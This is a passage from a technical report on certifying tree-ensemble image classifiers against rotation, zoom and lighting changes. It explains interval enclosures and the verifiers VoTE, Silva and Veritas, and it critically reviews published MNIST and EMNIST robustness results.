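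This loss grows quickly with the size of the sub-range. A rotation of 1 degree can move the source point of a pixel ten pixels from the centre by about 0.12 pixels along each axis. If the surrounding area is entirely white, the true value stays at 255, but the interval runs from 255 × 0.88² ≈ 197 to 255 × 1.12² ≈ 320 before clipping, by this report's arithmetic. With a sub-range of 0.01 degrees, it shrinks to between 254.4 and 255.6. Yang and colleagues used sub-ranges of 0.25 degrees for MNIST and 0.0002 degrees for CIFAR10. Covering rotations of up to 10 degrees either way at the finer setting takes 100,000 boxes per image.

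### Sampling first and correcting afterwards

DeepG, the system of Balunović and colleagues, starts from samples. For the MNIST pixel mentioned earlier, they sampled five angles between 0 and 45 degrees and fitted the line 1.07 − 0.9φ below the five pixel values, with φ in radians. The line is a valid lower bound at those angles but not throughout the range. At φ = 0 its value is 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value of 1.

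DeepG then searches for the largest violation. It splits the range of angles into pieces and computes the violation at the middle of each piece. It adds half the piece's width times a bound on the violation's slope, which gives a ceiling for the whole piece. The search keeps splitting the piece with the highest ceiling until no ceiling exceeds the largest violation found by more than a chosen tolerance. For this pixel, it found a largest violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by both amounts gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is sound at every angle.

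The correction of 0.08 is about 20 grey levels, far more than the 0.6 derived above, but DeepG had sampled only five angles over a much wider range. Its search also concentrates on the pieces where a violation is still possible, while a uniform grid checks the whole range equally finely.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless returned to a uniform grid in their 2026 successor, Super-DeepG, because graphics processors can evaluate all the points at once. For N equal pieces, the correction is the slope bound times the width of the range, divided by 2N. If both lines have zero slope, they become plain intervals, and the correction equals the margin derived above for the tree method. The crude slope bound for rotation is about 120 grey levels per degree, so reducing the margin from 0.6 to 0.1 would take about 6,000 angles.

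Super-DeepG tightens the correction further by computing a separate slope bound for each piece. In one MNIST rotation test, it took 0.40 seconds per image and DeepG took 211, and both certified the same share of images. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU.

Piecewise linear bounds are more precise because they use several lines below the pixel's curve and several above, shifted until they are sound. At each angle, the highest lower line and the lowest upper line give the bounds. Two lines per side can follow a curve with one sharp bend much more closely than a single line can. In the 2024 work, using two lines per side verified 48% of 50 MNIST images rotated by up to 10 degrees on a small convolutional network, compared with 20% using one.

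Tree verifiers can use only part of this work directly.

| Enclosure | What it produces | Can VoTE use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled minimum and maximum plus a margin | One interval per pixel | Yes |
| Interval arithmetic over sub-ranges | One interval per pixel for each sub-range | Yes, box by box or merged into one box |
| Sloping lines (DeepG, Super-DeepG) | Two lines per pixel | Only after flattening |
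| Piecewise linear bounds | Several lines per pixel | Only after flattening |

Flattening replaces the lower lines with the lowest value they allow anywhere in the range and the upper lines with the highest. The resulting interval is sound, so it can't be narrower than the pixel's true range, and it discards the slopes, which were the reason for fitting lines. If a verifier accepts only boxes, it is simpler to skip the lines and correct the sampled minimum and maximum. Merging the boxes of all sub-ranges is also sound, but keeping them separate can help avoid false alarms.

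### Rounding, interpolation and borders

All these margins depend on the software computing the formula exactly. MNIST and EMNIST images store grey levels as whole numbers. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used the Keras library to augment their training images but do not say which software rotated and scaled the test images, or whether it rounded the results.

Rounding affects the margin differently depending on where it happens. The table gives this report's figures for the rotation experiment. "Truncated" means the software drops the fraction, so 99.8 becomes 99.

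| Sampled copies | Images covered by the claim | Margin below, above | Lighting range still proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | Not rounded | 0.6, 0.6 | −1.4 to +2.4 |
| Rounded to nearest | Not rounded | 1.1, 1.1 | −0.9 to +1.9 |
| Truncated | Not rounded | 0.6, 1.6 | −1.4 to +1.4 |
| Rounded or truncated | Treated the same way | 1, 1 | −1 to +2 |

The last row follows because a change of less than one grey level can move a rounded value by at most one. The offsets of 2 and 3 are large enough in every case, so rounding alone would not invalidate the claim for rotated digits.

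The choice of interpolation could affect whether the box covers the angles between the samples. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the pixel closest to the source point, so values jump. Between two sampled angles, the source point moves up to 0.0033 pixels and may cross the corner of a white pixel's square. Both samples would then give 0 while an angle between them gives 255, and no small margin can cover that difference. A sound method would record every pixel whose square the source point touches. Cubic interpolation avoids the jumps, but it can change faster than bilinear interpolation and overshoot the values it blends, so it needs a larger margin.

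A fast bilinear routine may also take shortcuts, such as rounding each source coordinate to the nearest 1/32 of a pixel. The rounding error is at most 1/64 of a pixel in each direction, but it can change the result by up to 2 × 255/64 ≈ 8 grey levels. A proof for the exact formula would then guarantee little about the images the classifier receives.

The formula used here fades the image to black over one pixel at the border, so the slope bound of 361 still holds there. The bound also holds if the program fills the outside with copies of the border pixels. It fails under the abrupt cut-off in *TSS*, because a bright border pixel can then jump straight to black as the angle changes.

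Floating-point error, the rounding in computer arithmetic, is a lesser concern here. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to remain sound despite it and criticise two earlier network verifiers that do not. This report estimates the error in the pixel intervals at well under 0.01 grey levels, even in single precision, so rounding the margin up from 0.6008 to 0.62 would cover it.

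## Checking a box against every tree

Once every pixel has its interval, the rotation or zoom no longer matters. The verifier receives the box formed by these intervals and a trained ensemble, and must decide whether all images in the box get the same label. For a single tree, this takes one pass over the nodes. No known method is fast for every ensemble, although several tools can handle ensembles of some tens of trees that classify handwritten digits.

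### One tree

The verifier starts at the root with the whole box and cuts the box in two wherever both branches of a split are possible. For each leaf found this way, at least one image in the box reaches it. If all of these leaves favour the same label, the tree is stable on the box.

We can check the toy ensemble from the start of this report on the box where x₁ runs from 90 to 110 and x₂ from 50 to 70. Points in the box can pass or fail Tree 1's test of x₁, but their x₂ never exceeds 150, so they reach only two of the three leaves. One leaf favours A and the other favours B, so Tree 1 alone is not stable on this box.

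The verifier visits each node at most once, so the time grows linearly with the size of the tree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use the same kind of pass to measure how far an image is from the nearest change of label. For each leaf with a different label, they calculate how much each pixel's value would have to change to enter the leaf's box, and keep the largest of these changes. The smallest result over all such leaves is the distance. For the image (90, 80) and Tree 1, reaching one B leaf takes a change of just over 10 grey levels and reaching the other takes just over 70, so the distance is about 10 grey levels.

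### Why many trees are harder

An ensemble adds up scores from all its trees, so the verifier must also determine which leaves can occur together. With B trees of depth d, there are up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out. For 50 trees of depth 10, that is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

Many combinations are impossible. The toy trees have 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, but only five can occur, because no image has a second pixel that is both above 150 and at most 60. An early version of VoTE used such contradictions to rule out combinations and listed all the rest. This worked for a vehicle-collision problem with six inputs and up to 25 trees. For MNIST, listing the combinations over the whole space of images succeeded with four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so different trees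 test few of the same pixels and their tests seldom contradict each other.

There is also a theoretical obstacle. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that finding an input to which an ensemble gives a positive total score is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Their proof translates a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The translation works as follows:

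1. Each variable becomes one pixel, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables in turn.
3. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. Its leaf gets the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. All other leaves get the value 1.

With 13 clauses, an image that satisfies all of them scores 13. If any clause is false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. So a positive total is possible exactly when all the clauses can be true at once. The trees in this proof are only three levels deep, so the worst case is hard even for shallow trees, but Kantchelian and colleagues add that the ensembles people train in practice may be much easier.

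Chen and colleagues describe the cost more precisely. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs, an exact check takes time

min{ O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ) }

This is manageable with few trees or few inputs, but a digit classifier has many of both. By this report's reasoning, however, d need only count the pixels with at least one undecided split for a particular box, because the other pixels cannot affect any branch. A digit with large areas of plain background may therefore be much easier to check than if all 784 pixels counted.

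### How VoTE skips most combinations

The later version of VoTE combines a quick estimate with the exact search. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call the estimate an abstraction and the splitting that follows a refinement. The procedure is:

1. For each tree, find the lowest and highest score that each label can get within the current box.
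2. Add these up over all trees, which gives one interval per label for the total score.
3. If the original label wins whatever the values in the intervals, the box passes. If it cannot win, the box fails. Otherwise the result is "unsure".
4. If unsure, pick one tree and cut the box at that tree's leaves. Within each piece, this tree's score is a fixed number. Repeat from step 1 for every piece.

The table, calculated for this report, applies this to the toy ensemble and box above, with original label A. The scores for A and B add up to 1, so the ensemble predicts A if A's average score is above 0.5.

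| Part of the box | Tree 1, score for A | Tree 2, score for A | Average for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.80 | Unsure |
| x₁ at most 100 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 0.80 | Pass |
| x₁ above 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.55 | Unsure |
| x₁ above 100, x₂ at most 60 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | Pass |
| x₁ above 100, x₂ above 60 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | Fail |

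The verifier passes the part with x₁ at most 100 without splitting it at Tree 2's leaves, because Tree 1 contributes so much to A that Tree 2 cannot change the outcome. The verifier has to split the other part again, and it finds a region where B wins. That region contains the image (110, 70), the counterexample from the first section.

Refinement can also turn an "unsure" into a pass. Suppose two other trees both test the first pixel. One gives A a score of 0.3 up to grey level 100 and 0.8 above it, while the other gives 0.8 up to grey level 120 and 0.3 above it. If the pixel can take any value, the estimate for A's average runs from 0.3 to 0.8, which is too wide to settle the label. But the two low scores never occur together. After a split at 100, A's average is 0.55 on one side and between 0.55 and 0.80 on the other, so the box passes.

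The order of the trees affects the running time but not the answer. VoTE processes them in the order the model file lists them. Within a tree, it tries the smaller side of each split first, because contradictions tend to show up sooner there. In tests of the early version on MNIST forests, this was between 4.2 and 11.2 times faster than always starting with the left side or always starting with the right.

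Bounding each label's score separately can cause unnecessary splits when there are more than two labels. In an example made up for this report, one leaf gives labels A, B and C the scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A beats B by 0.2 in both leaves, but A's interval is 0.3 to 0.6 and B's is 0.1 to 0.4, so the intervals overlap and B can't be ruled out. Bounding the difference between two labels' scores would avoid this. Separate intervals take extra time but never lead to a wrong answer, because further splitting resolves the overlap.

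### Silva, and why nothing is lost on a box

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents a second tool, Silva, built on much the same idea. For each piece of the box, Silva keeps a list of labels that might win. It removes a label when that label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest. In the paper's example, four labels have the score intervals 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. Silva removes the second and fourth labels because the third scores at least 5, but it keeps the first, which could reach 6.

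If only the original label remains, Silva does not split the piece further. If the original label is no longer on the list, every image in the piece is a counterexample and the check fails. Otherwise Silva splits the piece at the leaves of the next tree. It starts with the pieces that look most likely to contain a counterexample, which saves time on boxes that fail. Ranzato and Zanella took an altered 7 from one failing box. Its pixels each differ from the original by at most one grey level, and a forest of 100 trees gave it equal scores for 2 and 7.

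Ranzato and Zanella prove the soundness and completeness result mentioned earlier for any kind of region that can represent both sides of every split exactly. Boxes meet this condition for one-pixel splits if the tool distinguishes "at most 100" from "above 100" at the boundary. The bounds on the scores always contain the true scores, so any pass or fail reached before every tree has been processed is correct. Once every tree has been processed, each label's total is a single number, so the tool can always decide. The process ends because the number of leaves is finite.

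The same argument applies to VoTE. Its designers had left the formal proofs to future work, and Ranzato and Zanella criticised their absence. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) then formalised the algorithm in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* and described it as sound and complete.

With exact arithmetic and enough time, a pass means that the box contains no counterexample, and a fail means that it contains at least one. A false alarm about a rotation can therefore occur only because the box includes images that the rotation cannot produce.

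A few details determine what "exact" means in practice:

- **Ties.** Silva counts a tie between two labels as instability. Software that always picks the lower digit in a tie would still label a 2 correctly if it tied with 7, so Silva can fail a box on which that software never changes its answer.
- **Whole grey levels.** Both tools treat a pixel as a real number. If one tree splits a pixel at 100 and another at 100.5, the piece in between contains no whole grey level, and a counterexample there could not be stored in an ordinary 8-bit image. Rounding all thresholds down to whole numbers first would remove such pieces without changing the label of any 8-bit image (this report's suggestion).
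- **Probabilities.** Boosting models often convert total scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The proof that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave for their quick estimate assumes that raising the scores never lowers a probability. By this report's check, softmax violates this: raising two scores from (1, 0) to (1, 2) lowers the first probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The remedy is to compare the plain sums instead.
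- **Rounding.** VoTE's first version used 32-bit numbers and added the trees before dividing, so that its rounding errors would match those of scikit-learn and CatBoost. Another library may round differently.

### Mixed-integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues use a general-purpose solver. They describe the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each threshold test has a variable that records its outcome, and each leaf has one that shows whether it is in use.

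For the toy ensemble (this report's translation), let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be 1 if x₁ ≤ 100, x₂ ≤ 60 and x₂ ≤ 150 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let a, b and c be Tree 1's leaves and d and e be Tree 2's. The program is

p₂ ≤ p₃

a + b + c = 1, a = p₁, b ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − c

d = p₂, e = 1 − p₂

0.9a + 0.4b + 0.2c + 0.7d + 0.3e ≤ 1

The first line requires a pixel of at most 60 to also be at most 150. The next two lines make each tree use the leaf its tests select. The last line requires A's total to be at most half of the available 2 points, so that B wins or ties.

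The published program then looks for the image closest to the original that satisfies all these constraints. It returns that image and its exact distance, but it does not take a box as input. By our reasoning, a box is easy to add, because a test's result is fixed whenever the pixel's interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. In the box from the earlier example, x₂ never exceeds 70, so p₃ must be 1, while p₁ and p₂ stay free. Setting both to 0 selects leaves b and e and gives A a total of 0.7, so the solver would find the same counterexample as before. Each pixel can have a different interval.

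In 2016, the solver found the closest counterexamples for a boosted model that told the digits 2 and 6 apart using 1,000 trees of depth 4. Kantchelian and colleagues had trained another model, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, to resist such counterexamples, and the search on that model had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

### Bounds from groups of trees

Chen and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are the leaves that the box can reach. A line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible combination of leaves, one from each tree, is then a clique, which is a set of nodes in which every pair is connected.

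It is enough to check boxes in pairs because if every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a point. This is true of intervals on a line, and it extends to boxes because each pixel can be treated separately. It is not true of all shapes, since three discs in a plane can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

Finding the best clique over all trees can still take exponential time, so the method can stop after looking at small groups. It lists all possible combinations within each group of, say, two trees, takes the one most favourable to the rival label, and adds up the results. This total is never too low, but it may be too high because the combinations chosen in different groups might contradict each other. If the rival label still loses, the check passes. If not, the method merges the groups into larger ones and tries again. Once one group contains all the trees, the answer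 is exact.

For a problem with ten digits, the method compares the original label with one rival at a time, using the difference between their scores. It accepts any box, including one with a different interval for each pixel. Only the first step changes, where the method discards the leaves that the box cannot reach.

On MNIST, the bounds were very close to the exact distances from mixed-integer programming and took far less time to compute. In the table, 1 is the full grey scale, and the distance is the largest change, applied to all pixels at once, that leaves the label unchanged. The exact figures are averages over 50 images, and the bounds are averages over 500.

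| Boosted model (2019) | Exact distance | Time per image | Bound | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.14 s |
| Trained to resist changes | 0.264 | 615 s | 0.253 | 12.6 s |

On other datasets the bound was looser, falling to 66% of the exact distance in the worst case. Each bound's time covers ten checks, because the program searches for the largest safe distance by repeated halving. A single box needs one check, which might take roughly a tenth as long.

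A distance of 0.011 is about 2.8 grey levels. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use lighting offsets of about that size, 2 grey levels down and 3 up, so a boosted model like this one could fail on many digits because of lighting alone, even without rotation.

### Veritas and stopping early

Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, criticize this method for taking a few very large steps. Each merge takes much more time and memory than the last, so in practice the method often stalls after two or three levels. Most of its computation goes to combinations that do not affect the bound, and it produces a counterexample only if it runs to the end.

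Their own tool, Veritas, builds up combinations one tree at a time and always continues with the most promising one. To judge a partial combination, it adds the scores so far to the highest score each remaining tree could contribute. No completion of that combination can score higher than this sum, so the highest sum among all partial combinations is a valid upper bound at any point in the search.

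In the toy example, Veritas would search for the largest lead of B over A (this report's calculation). Tree 1 gives B a lead of −0.8 or +0.2, and Tree 2 gives it −0.4 or +0.4. Starting with +0.2 allows a total of up to +0.6, while starting with −0.8 allows at most −0.4. Veritas therefore continues from +0.2 and adds Tree 2's +0.4, which completes a combination in which B wins. It does not search further in the part of the box where x₁ is at most 100.

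A variant of the search gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. It reaches complete combinations sooner, and each one provides a lower bound and an actual image. The box passes if the upper bound on B's lead is below zero, and fails if a complete combination puts B ahead. If time runs out before either happens, the bounds show how close the search is to an answer. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas is typically at least about ten times faster than exact methods.

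All of these engines can work with the boxes from the sampling method, though one needs a small extension.

| Engine | Different interval for each pixel? | What it returns | If stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoTE | Yes | Pass or fail | No answer for that image |
| Silva | Yes | Pass, or fail with a box of counterexamples | No answer for that image |
| Mixed-integer program | After fixing the decided tests | Closest image with another label | Best image found so far |
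| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Bound on the rival's score, exact at the end | A valid but looser bound |
| Veritas | Yes | Upper and lower bounds, and an image | Both bounds so far |

Sources disagree about whether VoTE returns counterexamples. According to the description of its first version, a failed check returns the offending region, but Ranzato and Zanella say that VoTE outputs no counterexamples. A counterexample is very useful for diagnosing a failed rotation check, because one can then check whether any angle produces a similar image.

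### How large an ensemble the tools could handle

The usual test on MNIST lets every pixel change by one grey level in either direction. The first table shows how long VoTE took in 2019 to check the whole test set of about 10,500 images on a desktop computer, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report.

| Trees | Depth | Random forest | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 7 s | 70 s |
| 50 | 5 | 851 s | 316 s |
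| 75 | 5 | No result | 13,239 s |
| 25 | 10 | 12 s | 293 s |
| 50 | 10 | 7,636 s | 23,292 s |
| 75 | 10 | No result | No result |

For forests, going from 25 to 50 trees of depth 10 made the check more than 600 times slower. Difficulty also varied widely across images, and in one of the longer runs a single image took 34% of the total time.

The number of pixels that can change matters at least as much as the number of trees. Checking the same forest of 75 trees of depth 10 took 141 seconds when only the pixels in a 5 × 5 window could change, with the window moved step by step across the image. When all 784 pixels could change, the check gave no result.

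Comparisons between VoTE and Silva depend on who did the comparing. In 2020, Ranzato and Zanella found Silva faster on the larger models, by a factor of 1.7 for a forest and 6.6 for boosting. In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found VoTE faster on most models. The later comparison is the fairer one, because it ran both tools on identical models with the same limit of 60 seconds per image, whereas in 2020 each tool had its own separately trained models. These are the 2021 results on a single processor core:

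| Model | Trees × depth | Time, Silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, Silva | Memory, VoTE | Unsolved images, Silva and VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 × 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 and 0 |
| Forest | 50 × 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 and 20 |
| Forest | 75 × 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 and 84 |
| Boosting | 100 × 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB | 0 and 0 |
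| Boosting | 150 × 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 and 68 |

Whenever the two tools solved the same number of images, they also found the same number to be robust, which is some evidence that both work correctly. VoTE uses much less memory because it finishes one piece of the box before it starts the next, so its memory grows only in proportion to the number of trees. This also makes it easy to run many images in parallel. On 32 cores, VoTE checked the forest of 75 trees in 296 seconds instead of 7,860, but left 95 images unsolved instead of 84.

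These limits date from 2019 to 2021 and depend on more than the number and depth of the trees. In the 2019 test, a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 labelled 95.7% of images correctly, was robust on 16.0% and took 23,292 seconds to check. In 2020, a boosted model of the same size and nearly the same accuracy was robust on 94.0%, and Silva checked it in one second. Neither work explains the difference. The training settings may be the cause, because they affect where the thresholds lie. For example, a background pixel at grey level 0 can rise to 1 in this test, which leaves a split at 0.5 undecided but not a split at 10.

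The boxes for rotated digits are much wider than those in these tests, so they leave more splits undecided, and proving stability can take longer. But they also contain more counterexamples, and the check ends as soon as it finds one.

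## What the published experiments measured

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani applied the method to 24 tree ensembles, and most of the boxes failed certification. Their best model was both correct and provably stable on 40.89% of handwritten digits. No model exceeded 3.51% on handwritten letters.

### Rotated digits and zoomed letters

| | First case study | Second case study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST, 10 digits | EMNIST-Letters, 26 letters in upper and lower case |
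| Geometric change | Rotation from 0 to 10° | Scaling from −10% to +10% |
| Lighting offsets | 2 darker, 3 brighter | 2 darker, 3 brighter |
| Original training images | 60,000 | 124,800 |
| Added training images | 60,000, randomly rotated by up to 10° either way | 124,800, randomly scaled by up to 10% either way |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For each case study, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained random forests with scikit-learn and boosted models with CatBoost. Both came in six sizes, from 3 trees of depth 3 to 20 trees of depth 5. The paper gives no other training settings, such as the learning rate for boosting.

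The two case studies use different images as well as different transformations, so comparing them can't establish whether zooming is harder to certify than rotation. By this report's arithmetic, the movements are about equally large. For a pixel ten pixels from the centre, the source point moves 1.75 pixels over the range of rotations and 2.02 over the range of zoom factors. But a letter has 25 possible incorrect labels, compared with nine for a digit, and the models label letters less accurately to begin with.

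### Four shares that add up to 100%

Ranzato and Zanella measure the share of test images in each of four groups, based on whether the classifier labels an image correctly and whether it is stable on that image. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use the same four shares.

| | Stable | Not stable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Robustness | Fragility |
| Wrong label | Vulnerability | Breakage |

Every test image falls into exactly one of the four categories, so the shares add up to 100%. Robustness plus fragility equals the accuracy, and vulnerability plus breakage equals the error rate. For the best digit model, robustness is 40.89%, fragility 38.67%, vulnerability 0% and breakage 20.44%. Images counted as "not stable" include false alarms, which are stable images that the verifier could not prove stable.

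These sums reveal two small misprints, neither of which affects any conclusion. For the smallest boosted letter model, the paper gives a breakage of 65.36%, but the other figures imply 63.56%, so two digits were probably swapped. For the boosted digit model with five trees of depth 3, it gives an accuracy of 71.60%, but robustness and fragility add up to 71.63%.

The zeros for vulnerability are stranger, because they occur in all 24 models. The smallest digit forest was stable on 1,436 (28%) of the 5,126 digits it labelled correctly, but on none of the 4,874 it mislabelled. By this report's count, none of the roughly 88,000 checks on mislabelled images across all the models passed. By contrast, Ranzato and Zanella, who let each pixel change by one grey level, found some vulnerability in every MNIST forest they list, up to 2.2%.

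The zeros may come from the check itself, though this is an inference from an earlier version of the tool. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani defined VoTE's robustness check to compare each result with the true label, so an image that the model mislabels fails at once, however stable the wrong label is. If the 2023 version kept that comparison, breakage is just the error rate and the zeros don't measure how stable the wrong labels are. The robustness and fragility figures would still be right, because they count only correctly labelled images.

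### The results

The tables show accuracy and robustness in per cent, and the time to check all 10,000 images. Fragility is the difference between accuracy and robustness.

**MNIST digits, rotation and lighting**

| Trees × depth | Forest: accuracy | Forest: robustness | Forest: time | Boosting: accuracy | Boosting: robustness | Boosting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 51.26 | 14.36 | 0.21 s | 61.75 | 13.61 | 0.40 s |
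| 5 × 3 | 57.26 | 7.03 | 0.22 s | 71.60 | 15.81 | 0.26 s |
| 5 × 5 | 76.59 | 2.75 | 0.22 s | 79.56 | 40.89 | 0.26 s |
| 10 × 5 | 80.23 | 0.69 | 0.23 s | 87.16 | 31.00 | 0.56 s |
| 15 × 5 | 81.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 s | 89.94 | 23.74 | 13.33 s |
| 20 × 5 | 83.20 | 1.37 | 1.81 s | 91.61 | 20.21 | 168.12 s |

**EMNIST letters, scaling and lighting**

| Trees × depth | Forest: accuracy | Forest: robustness | Forest: time | Boosting: accuracy | Boosting: robustness | Boosting: time |
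|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 30.85 | 2.34 | 0.22 s | 36.44 | 1.55 | 0.19 s |
| 5 × 3 | 35.39 | 1.72 | 0.24 s | 43.92 | 1.43 | 0.22 s |
| 5 × 5 | 45.83 | 3.46 | 0.23 s | 50.75 | 2.23 | 0.26 s |
| 10 × 5 | 51.27 | 2.99 | 0.33 s | 61.83 | 0.68 | 0.79 s |
| 15 × 5 | 53.42 | 2.83 | 2.01 s | 68.04 | 0.13 | 21.50 s |
| 20 × 5 | 54.41 | 3.51 | 6.10 s | 71.56 | 0.10 | 264.69 s |

The most accurate letter model passed the check on only 10 of the 7,156 letters it labelled correctly. Those 10 passes may not be certificates, because nobody has shown that the boxes used for the letters cover the zoom factors between the sampled ones.

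Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani write that boosting did slightly better than forests on the digits. "Slightly" understates the difference between 40.89% and 2.75%, though the forest was ahead at the smallest size. On the letters, the forest was more robust at all six sizes.

### Do more trees lower robustness?

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that adding trees improves accuracy but lowers robustness. This clearly holds for boosted models of depth 5. With 20 trees instead of 5, the digit model labelled 1,205 more digits correctly but was provably stable on 2,068 fewer. The robustness of the boosted letter models fell from 2.23% to 0.10%.

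In the forests of depth 5, robustness fell and then rose again. On the letters, it fell from 3.46% to 2.83% and then rose to 3.51%. On the digits, it fell to 0.69% with 10 trees and then doubled to 1.37% with 20.

Small differences between forests may be due to chance. This report estimates that a share near 3%, measured on 10,000 test images, has a sampling error of about ±0.3 percentage points, and training adds more randomness. Ranzato and Zanella could not explain why two separately trained forests in their comparison, each with 50 trees of depth 5, were robust on 17.8% and 14.2% of digits. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report a single model for each size. The halving for boosted digit models is too large to dismiss as chance, but a change from 0.69% to 1.37% might not recur after retraining.

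### Overfitting or too many pixels

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani take the drop in robustness as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models learned accidental details of their training images. When models overfit, their accuracy on new images usually stalls or falls as they grow. In these experiments, that accuracy rose with every increase in model size, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on the training images for comparison. The models may still have overfitted, because a model can label ordinary test digits well while relying on single pixels that a small rotation changes.

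Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave the same explanation in 2019 for their vehicle-collision models, which became less robust as the trees got deeper. Depth had no consistent effect in the 2023 experiments. With five trees, increasing the depth from 3 to 5 made the digit forest less robust but made the boosted digit model and both letter models more robust.

An alternative explanation is that ensembles with more trees use more pixels. The box lets each pixel take its worst value independently, so each additional pixel adds combinations the verifier must check but no single angle or zoom factor can produce. Verified robustness could then fall even if the larger ensemble classified actual rotated images just as well.

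The number of splits roughly indicates how many pixels a model uses. Ranzato and Zanella note that CatBoost uses the same split across an entire level of a tree. A boosted tree of depth 5 therefore has at most 5 different splits, while a forest tree of the same depth can have 31. By this report's count, the boosted models of depth 5 have at most 25 different splits with 5 trees and 100 with 20 trees, while the forests can have 155 and 620.

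On the digits, models with fewer splits are generally more robust. Among the forests, robustness falls from 14.36% to 7.03%, 2.75% and 0.69% as the maximum number of splits rises from 21 to 35, 155 and 310. But the most robust boosted model has up to 25 splits, while the smallest has up to 9. On the letters, the forests are more robust than the boosted models despite having many more splits. The number of pixels therefore cannot fully explain the differences in robustness.

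Earlier noise tests are also evidence against a simple version of this explanation. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let the pixels in a 5 × 5 window change by one grey level, robustness rose with the number of trees. At depth 10, increasing the number of trees from 25 to 75 raised robustness from 74.8% to 82.2% for forests and from 66.0% to 75.1% for boosting. A small window leaves most trees unaffected, so an extra tree's vote is likely to stay the same, whereas in a rotation box it is more likely to be one that can change.

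Only boosting loses robustness so steadily, which may be because the two kinds of ensemble combine their trees differently. This is this report's conjecture, and the numbers in the following example are made up. Suppose five boosted trees give the correct label a lead of 2.0 on the original image, and the lowest lead anywhere in the box is 0.5, so the box passes. Two more trees each add 0.1 to the lead on the original image, but each can also subtract 0.3 elsewhere in the box. If both can do so where the lead was lowest, it drops to −0.1 and the box fails, although the lead on the original image has grown to 2.2.

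A forest averages its trees, which are all grown in the same way. If the lead in each tree never falls below 0.1, the average lead can't either, whether the forest has 5 trees or 20. Adding trees should therefore make the result depend less on chance without steadily lowering it. The results for the letter forests roughly match this.

An overfitted model should mislabel many actual rotated images, whereas a model that fails only because of unreal pixel combinations should label those images correctly. The method already generates 1,001 rotated copies of each digit, so running the classifier on them would be an easy first test. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani don't report how many of these copies the classifier mislabels.

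### How much of the failure is due to lighting

All 24 models were tested against geometric and lighting changes together, and the paper includes no run with lighting alone. Lighting could account for many of the failures. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that a forest of 25 trees of depth 5 was robust on only 13.6% of digits, with changes of one grey level per pixel and no rotation. The rotation boxes contain all these one-level changes, because they include the unrotated digit and have offsets of 2 and 3. If the 2023 forests were similar, most digits would fail under lighting changes alone.

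Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani show a few counterexamples for MNIST and highlight the changed pixels in pink because the changes are almost invisible to the naked eye. A rotation of several degrees would be easy to see.

The 2019 and 2023 results for boosted models are not directly comparable. In 2019, a boosted model of 25 trees of depth 5 was robust on 8.5% of digits under the one-level changes. The 2023 model, with 20 trees, reached 20.21%, even though its boxes allow far more change. The earlier noise tests showed that boosted models of the same size can differ greatly in robustness, so the 2023 percentages may depend on training settings that the paper does not list.

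### What the augmented training shows

Every model in the 2023 experiments was trained on augmented data, with one randomly rotated or scaled copy of each original image. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that even these models can't handle the combined changes. They say this confirms for trees what Engstrom and colleagues found for neural networks.

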